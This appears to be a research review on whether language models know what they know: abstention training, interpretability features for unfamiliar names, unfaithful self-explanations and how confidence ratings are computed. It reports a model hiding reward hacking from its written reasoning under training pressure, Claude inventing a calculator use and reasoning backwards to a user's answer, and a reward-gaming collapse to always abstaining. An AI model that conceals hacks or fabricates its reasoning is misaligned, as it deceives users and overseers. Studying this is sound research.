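The difference between agreement and d′ matters for strong models. Park and colleagues tested three commercial models, all since superseded. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement, 91%, but the lowest d′, 0.68, because it claimed to know 96% of the answers. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had d′ values of 0.94 and 0.95. Even so, when Claude said it didn't know an answer, it got the question right 82% of the time.

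To improve this, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of a model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, and had every copy answer both kinds of question. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a yes or no that matched the result. The changes in high-scoring copies then counted for more in the next version of the model, and the cycle repeated. Both points were necessary, because when the researchers rewarded only the match, with the same training settings, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. It then assessed itself perfectly but gave no useful answers.

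After this training, the d′ of a 3B Qwen model rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and four other small models reached about 0.9. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training. When Park and colleagues told the 3B model to reply "I don't know" where appropriate, its choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. They also tried training for calibration, which cut the 3B model's calibration error from 73% to 2% but raised d′ only to 0.41. The model's confidence became right on average but not much better at identifying errors.

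The d′ measure corrects only for a general tendency to answer yes. A model that answered yes to easy-looking questions and no to hard-looking ones could still score well without using any information about its own knowledge. Park and colleagues tried to rule out one such shortcut, familiarity with the question, by teaching a 1.5B model facts about invented events that couldn't have appeared in its earlier training. They then trained it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia and tested its judgements on the invented facts. Its d′ was 0.65, up from 0.20 before the judgement training.

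The experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that the model was drawing on its internal state and not on familiarity. The model learned the invented facts from pairs of questions and answers, so the questions it could answer were also more likely to be ones it had seen. Answering yes whenever a question looked familiar would therefore work on them too. The model's yes-or-no replies were also wrong 51% of the time, against 46% before, so a higher d′ did not make them more reliable for someone taking them at face value. Schunn, Reder and colleagues solved the familiarity problem for people by showing them some arithmetic problems often while giving them little chance to learn the answers. Researchers could do the same here by training a model repeatedly on some invented questions without their answers, then checking whether it answers yes when asked whether it knows the answers.

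## What circuit tracing shows about "I don't know" and about self-explanation

Fu and colleagues found which layers matter most when a model judges whether it can answer a question, but not what those layers compute. To learn that, researchers have to break the activations into parts they can interpret. Studies that did so suggest that some models say "I don't know" largely because they don't recognise a name. If that is right, researchers can compare this cause with the reason the model gives.

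### Breaking activations into features

Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time, because each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites them as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has a fixed direction in the activations. Adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths roughly restores the original:

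activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b,

where each a is a feature's strength, each d is its direction and b is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to restore the activations accurately while using few features at once. They then read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas". They can also use a feature's direction for steering.

Circuit tracing also maps how features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million interpretable features replaced some of its components. For a given prompt, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. With the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is",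 features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the model wrote "Sacramento".

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are the successes. The stand-in model also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph that passes such tests is therefore good evidence that a process contributes to an answer, but much weaker evidence that no other process does.

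### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then selected the features that most reliably activated for one group and not the other across all four types of name.

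In the 2B model, the best known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Steering with these features changed whether the model answered. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The experiment used random features as a comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

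Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a version of the model without chat training, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model could already recognise names and that chat training connected this ability to refusing.

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attended less to the name, even for familiar names. If the feature has the same effect in ordinary use, it both registers a gap in the model's knowledge and helps cause the failure of recall that the model then reports.

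Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma yes-or-no questions about its own knowledge, such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma leaned towards yes even for names it didn't know. Adding the unknown-name feature to questions about known names moved its answers towards no, and adding the known-name feature to questions about unknown names moved them slightly towards yes. So the features influence what the model says about its knowledge as well as whether it refuses. But a yes or no only expresses how sure the model is, without giving a reason.

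### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, outside a chat, it wrote "Pickleball". Such a guess is reasonable in a text-completion task, where a sport is most likely to come next, but chat training discourages it.

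In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that are active in any user-assistant conversation switched this group on, so "can't answer" seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names also activated the group, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

The same question about Michael Jordan produced "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which weakened or turned off the "can't answer" features. On this account, declining is the default unless recognition suppresses it, so it requires no special detection of ignorance.

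When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, and in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

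Because the mechanism responds to names, it can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

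Similarly, people expected to retrieve answers they had never learned when an arithmetic problem looked familiar. Lindsey and colleagues accept that Claude may just be guessing from the name what it is likely to know, without any deeper awareness of its own knowledge. An outside observer could make the same guess by judging how famous someone is, but Claude's guess could be more accurate because it depends on what Claude itself recognises.

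### Whether the model ordinarily uses these features

Steering a feature can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature. Ferrando and colleagues added a direction about twice as large as the activations, which might trigger processes that ordinary questions never trigger. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by setting features only to strengths they take on ordinary questions.

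Repeating the published steering on 400 questions about unknown names raised the share that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Changing the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (interval −1.2 to 4.2) when the feature was set near the top of its natural range, and by 12 points when it was set to the extreme value that steering produces.

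They next exchanged feature values between pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. The model declined to answer the unknown-name questions 28 percentage points more often. Installing a feature means copying its value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one, and removing it means copying in the other direction. The table gives the share of the difference in declining that each exchange accounted for. The last two rows use a broader direction, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. The Llama row uses its own set of pairs.

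| What the researchers exchanged | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the results for the two single features was clearly different from zero. The features are good indicators of whether the model knows a name, but at natural strengths they seem to do little to make it decline to answer.

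Familiarity itself may still matter. Che and Li also asked about 500 things by both a common name and a rare alias, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Using the common name instead of the alias raised the share of correct answers by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at one layer from the last token of the common name into the question with the alias raised it by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-name feature changed it by −0.2 points. The activations at the name therefore carried nearly all of the benefit, but this one feature did not. The result for the Llama direction also suggests that a broader representation of unfamiliarity can make a model decline to answer.

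The removal figures could understate a feature's role, because other parts of the network may compensate for a change at one token. When Che and Li set a direction that controls a different kind of refusal to zero at one layer and token, refusals fell by 5 points, but removing it everywhere reduced them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction throughout the model, and refusals about unknown names fell sharply. This is better evidence than their steering results that the direction ordinarily contributes to these refusals, although removing it everywhere can also disrupt other computations that depend on it.

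Che and Li cite two other 2026 audits that also separate detecting from controlling. In one, the direction that detected invented names could differ from the direction that steered refusals. In the other, steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration.

Che and Li did not test the Claude circuit. It involves groups of features rather than one, which may make it more robust, but it is open to the same objection because it required strong interventions. The most defensible conclusion from both models is that an unfamiliar name is a major cause of declining to answer, but how the name leads to the refusal inside the model is only partly known.

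### Checking "I have no reliable records"

If an unfamiliar name causes a refusal, a researcher can compare that cause with the model's stated reason. Claude's reply about Batkin was "I cannot find a definitive record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin". This is loosely close to the truth, because the model didn't recognise the name, but it literally describes a search through records, and nothing in the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe resembles a search. Claude's reply about Batson, that it had no reliable information about a specific paper, describes the same kind of state more accurately.

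"Records of minor players are sparse" is a claim about the world, not the model. A lack of records could explain why the model doesn't recognise a name. But the model could also fail to recognise a well-documented person whose name is misspelled, as in "Michael Joordan". The mechanism would produce the same doubt, but the explanation about sparse records would be false.

Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues ran this check on stated reasons, but some of the published steering experiments come close. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information", which gives a reason for refusing. If the model gave this reason after the researchers had steered it to refuse a question about a famous player, the reason was wrong, because the added feature had caused the refusal. The researchers used the phrases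 only for counting and did not assess whether the reasons were true.

Che and Li used another model to sort replies into six categories. Four counted as declining, including uncertainty about the answer, a claimed inability to answer, and rejection of the name or premise as invalid. Their main measure combines these four. Separate counts would show whether changing the name's familiarity also changes the kind of reason the model gives for declining.

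For a fuller check, researchers could copy the activations from an unfamiliar name into a question about a famous person, then ask the model why it was unsure. A faithful answer would mention not recognising the name. They could also use familiar names and create doubt in another way, such as by asking about a fact on which sources disagree. If the model gave poor records as the reason in both cases, the explanation would probably be a stock phrase.

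Even success on the first set would need careful interpretation, because causal bypassing could produce it. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model began to answer. In ordinary text, the feature was active on passages about missing information, such as a news report saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It also made the model more likely to output words associated with the unknown. A feature like this could make a model write that something "has not been disclosed" regardless of why the model was uncertain.

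### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

For simple arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues did compare a model's explanation with its internal process. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table. It responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and leads to an answer ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

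When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation that contained this question and found the same features as before, so the longer prompt had not made the model switch methods.

The explanation was partly right, since Claude did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. But the carrying and the separate sum of the tens do not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because training adjusts a model's internal processes until its answers are right, whereas its explanations imitate ones in the training text. Another model asked to guess how Claude had reached 95 would probably describe carrying too, so the explanation is not evidence that Claude has access to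 its own computation.

Independent evidence indicates that the last-digit feature takes part in the model's arithmetic. The feature was also active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal numbers its volumes by year, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This supports the last-digit path but doesn't rule out a carrying process that the method missed.

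One could also object that people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a method that justifies the answer, not a history of the calculation, and carrying does justify 95. Someone who asks "why are you unsure?" may likewise want either good grounds for the doubt or an account of what produced it. A user deciding whether to trust the model needs to know which of these the answer provides.

### Causes that written reasoning leaves out

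An explanation given after an answer might be inaccurate just because it comes too late to affect the answer. Models that write out their reasoning first could do better, since the written steps can affect the answer. But earlier research had found that this reasoning can also misrepresent the model's actual process, and Lindsey and colleagues traced examples in Claude where the written reasoning matched that process and others where it didn't.

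In the successful case, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph indicated that it had computed this. In the other cases, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one.

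In the last case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, which it presented as a step towards the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one, but the same change in the square-root problem did not alter its answer. This comparison is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting features correctly.

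Training can also make a model omit a cause it used to mention. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google examined how this affected reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

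Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

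The run was small and was not part of any production model. At the end, the written reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the model's hacks, so it had become less informative but was still of some use. The figures rule out the reassuring explanation that mentions of hacking fell because the model hacked less.

A similar problem could affect explanations of uncertainty. If a developer penalised vague or embarrassing reasons for doubt, such as "I'm only guessing from the name", a model might learn to give more respectable reasons while the causes of its doubt stayed the same. A good place to look for this would be the stage of Fu and colleagues' training that rewards a model for explaining why it can't answer. If the model became better at judging which questions it can answer, that would not show that its explanations had become more faithful.

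## How a model produces a confidence rating

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but the researchers did not find that step in its circuit. A confidence rating could be unreliable in the same way. A model that writes "40% sure" may be reporting an estimate it formed earlier, or it may look back over the question and answer only when asked and produce a number that fits them.

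Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model computes its confidence automatically while it answers, stores it in its activations and retrieves it when asked. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, it computes its confidence only when asked.

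### Two positions in the prompt

The researchers first had Gemma answer trivia questions. They then showed it each question again with its own answer, followed by instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without any reasoning or explanation. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so Gemma's next token was the start of a label. Because each label started with a different token, that token was enough to identify the rating.

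The most important position is the newline right after the answer. Gemma processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so at the newline it has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If information at the newline affects the rating, Gemma computed that information before processing the request. The other important position is the final colon, where Gemma produces the rating. For comparison, the researchers also intervened at the token just after the newline.

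A weakness of this layout is that it most directly shows what Gemma does when it rereads an answer, rather than when it first writes one. Kumaran and colleagues say that both produce the same activations at the newline, but that is true only if all the earlier text is the same, and here it differed. When Gemma first answered, its prompt began with the rating instructions. In the main experiments, the prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before. Gemma's ratings on the two occasions correlated at 0.63, so they were similar but far from identical.

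### Steering, patching and ablation

To build a steering direction, the researchers took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply encode whether an answer was correct. If Gemma computes confidence just in time, adding this direction at the newline should not change the rating, because there is no confidence signal there to strengthen. If Gemma stores its confidence at the newline, steering there should change the rating and should work at earlier layers than steering at the colon.

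The results matched the second prediction. Steering at the newline raised or lowered ratings most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the first token of the answer. It also changed ratings at the answer's last token, but the researchers left that position out of most later experiments because it carries the content of the answer as well as any judgement of it.

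The researchers used patching to test whether the newline's activations are enough to produce a rating. For 200 questions with high ratings, they replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other answers. This removed the information about what the answer was, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer. If the just-in-time hypothesis is right, restoring the newline's activations should not raise the rating, because Gemma would still have to compute it from the corrupted answer when the request came.

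Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon at late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but both hypotheses predict this because the colon's late activations turn directly into the rating.

The third experiment, ablation, tested whether Gemma needs the newline to produce its rating. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the newline's activations with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, which removed anything specific to the current question. This only partly disrupted the ratings, with the largest effect at layer 25, which suggests that Gemma uses the newline but does not rely on it alone.

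### Swapping confidence between questions

The newline might hold information about the answer without any judgement of it. To test this, the researchers moved newline activations from one question to another. Each high-confidence or low-confidence question received activations either from a different question at the same confidence level or from one at the opposite level. They matched the pairs for length. If the newline held only content, activations from another question should have disrupted the rating by about the same amount whatever that question's confidence level.

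Ratings moved towards the donor's. A low-confidence donor lowered a high rating, and a high-confidence donor raised a low one. Both shifts exceeded the disruption caused by a same-confidence donor. The effect peaked at layer 26.

Kumaran and colleagues take this to rule out that the newline merely carries content that correlates with confidence, which seems too strong. The newline after "1931" might carry information about the goalkeeper's unfamiliar name. Moving that information into a question about Michael Jordan could then lower the rating there, even if Gemma had not yet used the unfamiliarity to judge its confidence. The newline might store one input to the rating, which Gemma combines with others only when asked for the rating.

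Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, dealt with part of this problem by building their steering direction from differences in stated confidence within a single question. This held the topic, difficulty and any unfamiliar names constant. Steering with this direction also changed stated confidence, with the most stable results at the answer token.

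### Cutting the connections

Researchers can also stop one token from attending to another by setting the attention weights between them to zero. The colon would need to attend to the question and answer if Gemma worked out its confidence only when it was needed, but to the newline if Gemma retrieved a stored estimate.

In the original prompt, blocking either route had no more effect than the control. But more than a hundred tokens of instructions separated the newline from the colon, and the information could have travelled through them, so the researchers also used a short prompt that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often each block changed the first token of the rating.

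| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Colon reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Colon reading the newline | about 21% |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | about 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
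| Long | The same, except that the newline can read the answer | 40% |

The results for the short prompt are the most direct evidence for storage. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed twice as many ratings as the control, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer had its effect in earlier layers (22 to 28). That order fits with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

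However, nearly four-fifths of the ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked attention from the colon to the newline. They blocked it in only 12 layers at a time, so some information may have passed through the others. The measure also counts a change from 8 to 7 the same as a change from 8 to 0, so it doesn't show how far the ratings moved.

The long prompt gives Gemma more opportunity for just-in-time computation than Kumaran and colleagues allow. They conclude that Gemma doesn't compute confidence from scratch at the colon, but it could do so earlier, at the instruction tokens, after the request has begun. The last row of the table suggests that those tokens matter. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so later tokens must normally take something useful from the answer directly. Gemma could be using them to judge the answer afresh or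 to pick up a signal already present at the answer's last token. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### What the newline contains

If a rating reflected only how probable the answer was, log-probabilities should explain most of the variance in ratings. The researchers tested this on 3,000 questions, using six measures of the answer tokens' log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first value and last value. Together, these measures explained about 10% of the variance in ratings. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

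The paper also gives a much higher figure for the newline. A probe that predicted ratings from activations alone explained about 75% of the variance there, compared with 20% at the token just before the answer. The 38% counts only what the newline adds to the log-probabilities, but they explain 10%, which is too little to account for the gap. A likelier cause is the setting that stops a probe from fitting noise, which the researchers fixed in advance for one analysis and tuned for the other. On either figure, the newline predicts ratings much better than the log-probabilities do.

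Probes could also decode the ratings from the token after the newline, but steering and patching that token had no effect. The evidence that the newline plays a causal role therefore comes from the interventions.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The signal differs from the log-probabilities but isn't necessarily more accurate. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the ratings. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that ratings mainly reflect readiness to stand by an answer. The comparison with log-probabilities also leaves out repeated sampling, the other common measure of intrinsic uncertainty, which might explain more of the variation.

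### First-order or second-order confidence

In Fleming and Daw's terms, first-order confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice, and second-order confidence uses evidence that is partly separate. For a language model, the first-order source would be the probabilities that selected the answer. Kumaran and colleagues favour the second-order account because log-probabilities explained little of the confidence ratings, and because steering, patching and ablating activations at the token just before the answer had no effect on the ratings, even though those activations determine the answer's first token.

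The separation may be less clear in multiple-choice questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma's activations just before it chose an option explained up to 39% of the variance in its later ratings. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of it. Gemma has processed every option by the time it chooses, so it can begin to evaluate them before it picks one. These are probe results, so they don't show that the ratings depend on the signal present before the choice.

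Models have a usable first-order signal. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had more contrast. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, before the model converted them into probabilities. As the images became easier, the gap grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong.

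A first-order theory predicts the shrinking gap. On an easy image, the evidence strongly favours the right answer, so the model goes wrong only when irrelevant details make a wrong answer score slightly higher. The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. These tests measured answer scores, not written ratings, so they don't rule out second-order ratings. A model could have a good first-order signal but make little use of it when it writes a number.

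A second-order system should also be able to reject its own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its trivia answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but only 68% of its wrong ones. They argue that a first-order system could not reject its own answers, but this is true only when there are two possible answers. When there are many, the most likely answer may have a probability of only 0.3, and a first-order system could report that it is probably wrong.

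Better evidence comes from the wrong answers alone. Gemma's earlier confidence ratings predicted which of these it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while log-probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). The ratings and the rejections therefore both depend on some information that the log-probabilities don't capture. This supports the second-order account, at least for factual questions like these.

### Other models and other routes

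The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on a 0–100 scale, on maths problems and on multiple-choice questions. Interventions at the newline generally changed ratings, but the same interventions at the next token did not. Steering affected Qwen less than Gemma.

Results for Magistral Small, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, were mixed. When the researchers corrupted the question, the written reasoning and the answer, restoring the newline still recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swaps also changed the ratings, mainly by raising low ones, possibly because Magistral had rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". However, ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the next token.

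Probes found information about the rating throughout Magistral's reasoning, with as much at its last token as at the newline. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that when the newline is missing, the model can use this information from the reasoning at the colon. That is plausible, but they propose it to explain a failed prediction and do not test it by removing both sources. Vision-language models may work differently. When *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid a model's entire reasoning from the tokens that produce the rating, confidence rose, and none of the models tested relied consistently on the content of their reasoning.

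The separate experiments on error detection are better evidence for a backup route. When researchers corrupted the answer and then restored Gemma's newline, the model recovered about 74% of its ability to detect errors, yet ablating the newline alone had no effect. Ablating it together with the answer's last token did more damage than ablating the last token alone. The newline therefore seems to hold information that is also available at the end of the answer, so the model can make much of the judgement from the newline but doesn't need it.

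Other parts of the network may raise a rating for reasons mostly unrelated to the answer's quality. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen and Llama models with about 3 billion parameters. They focused on cases where the model was confidently wrong and replacing its answer with the true one sharply lowered its confidence. In these cases, a small group of components in the middle and late layers raised the rating, acting at the last token before the number. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, cut the models' preference for high ratings over low ones by 74–79%.

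In one example, the model answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", with the wrong but plausible "priest", or with the irrelevant "board game". Across the Qwen model's answers to one set of questions, all three kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high ratings by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 on the researchers' scale). The components respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is correct.

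Zhao and colleagues didn't test the newline, so these components might act on a stored signal or bypass it. Because of the cases they chose, their results also can't show how often ratings work this way. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that models partly imitate the way their training text expresses certainty, which may also influence the rating.

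### A number without a reason

Part of Gemma's confidence rating depends on a state that forms after the answer is complete but before the rating is requested. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a confidence rating is "not post-hoc reconstruction". They are right that Gemma doesn't make up the whole number when asked, but it still judges the answer after completing it.

The second-order account limits what the rating can be faithful to. Suppose Gemma gave 1931 a probability of 0.36 when it answered, and later rated its confidence in that answer at 40%. On this account, the 40% comes mostly from Gemma's evaluation of "1931" as an answer to the question, and the match with 0.36 could be largely a coincidence. The rating could be faithful to that evaluation but do little to explain why Gemma's probability was split between birth years. Evidence for second-order confidence is therefore also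 evidence that the rating is only weakly linked to the process that produced the answer.

All of these experiments concern how uncertain the model is, not why. In the main prompt, the researchers told Gemma not to explain its rating, so it gave no reasons they could check. The steering direction runs from low confidence to high, and it doesn't distinguish doubt caused by a lack of records from doubt caused by two players having the same name. The newline's activations may also contain information about the kind of doubt, but the researchers did not look for it.

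If a user asked Gemma why it was only 40% sure, it could draw on the whole conversation to write its explanation. It could take the 40% from the stored signal and the reason, "records of minor players are sparse", from what people usually write about obscure footballers. The rating would then be faithful and the reason confabulated, even if both appeared in the same sentence.

Researchers could test Gemma's stated reasons more strictly by swapping activations at the newline than by copying them from an unfamiliar name, because they could hold the level of doubt constant. They would take newline activations from two questions with the same low rating, one doubtful because of thin records and the other because of a shared name, and see whether Gemma's stated reason changed depending on which question the activations came from.

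## What a confidence rating measures

Gemma's confidence rating depends partly on a state that forms just after the answer, but the experiments that found this state don't establish what it represents. The rating could estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, which is what the prompt asked for, or it could reflect the model's tendency to keep its answer. These are hard to tell apart without measuring both, because a sensible model would keep answers that are probably correct.

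### Keeping or withholding an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran adapted a design from research on rodents, in which an animal makes a choice and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. In the first phase of Kumaran's version, a language model answers a question and then, in a separate conversation, rates its confidence in the answer with one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and is told for the first time that it can abstain. It either commits, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

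Kumaran first ran this on four models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The questions covered trivia (from SimpleQA) and science and mathematics (from MMLU-Pro). For comparison, each answer also had a calibrated log-probability, based on the probability the model gave its chosen option and rescaled to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

For either measure, the decision–truth gap is

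gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The first term measures how well the score separates answers the model later kept from those it withheld, and the second measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 4's labels on the trivia questions, the gap was 0.796 − 0.533 = 0.263. The ratings predicted well whether the model would keep an answer, but they were hardly better than chance at predicting whether it was right.

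| Model | Trivia, ratings | Trivia, log-probability | Science, ratings | Science, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The median gap was +0.13 for the labels and +0.018 for the log-probabilities. For numerical ratings it was +0.20, excluding one case in which Gemma 4 rated almost everything 100. The second-phase prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. This warning might have distorted the decisions. Removing it cut GPT-4o's abstentions on trivia from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for the labels was still +0.16.

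Averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted abstention about as well as the log-probabilities did (0.74 and 0.73). The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness was larger for the ratings because they were much worse at predicting correctness (0.59 against about 0.70). That they still predicted abstention equally well suggests that they contain other information relevant to the decision to abstain.

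### The threshold objection

A positive gap doesn't prove that a rating measures anything besides correctness. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, the forecast predicts perfectly whether they take an umbrella and only fairly well whether it rains, but it is still a forecast of rain. Similarly, a model could estimate how likely its answer is to be correct and abstain whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. The estimate would then predict abstention better than correctness because the model used it to decide whether to abstain.

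To test this, Kumaran removed from each rating the part that the log-probability could account for. For example, if answers with a certain log-probability usually get a rating of 70 and the model rates one of them 85, the residual is +15. Kumaran argues that if ratings are just noisy estimates of correctness, the residuals are noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If ratings also reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer, the residuals should predict abstention but not correctness.

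The results fit the second prediction. When Kumaran removed the log-probabilities from the ratings, what remained predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance (0.49). When Kumaran removed the ratings from the log-probabilities, what remained still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

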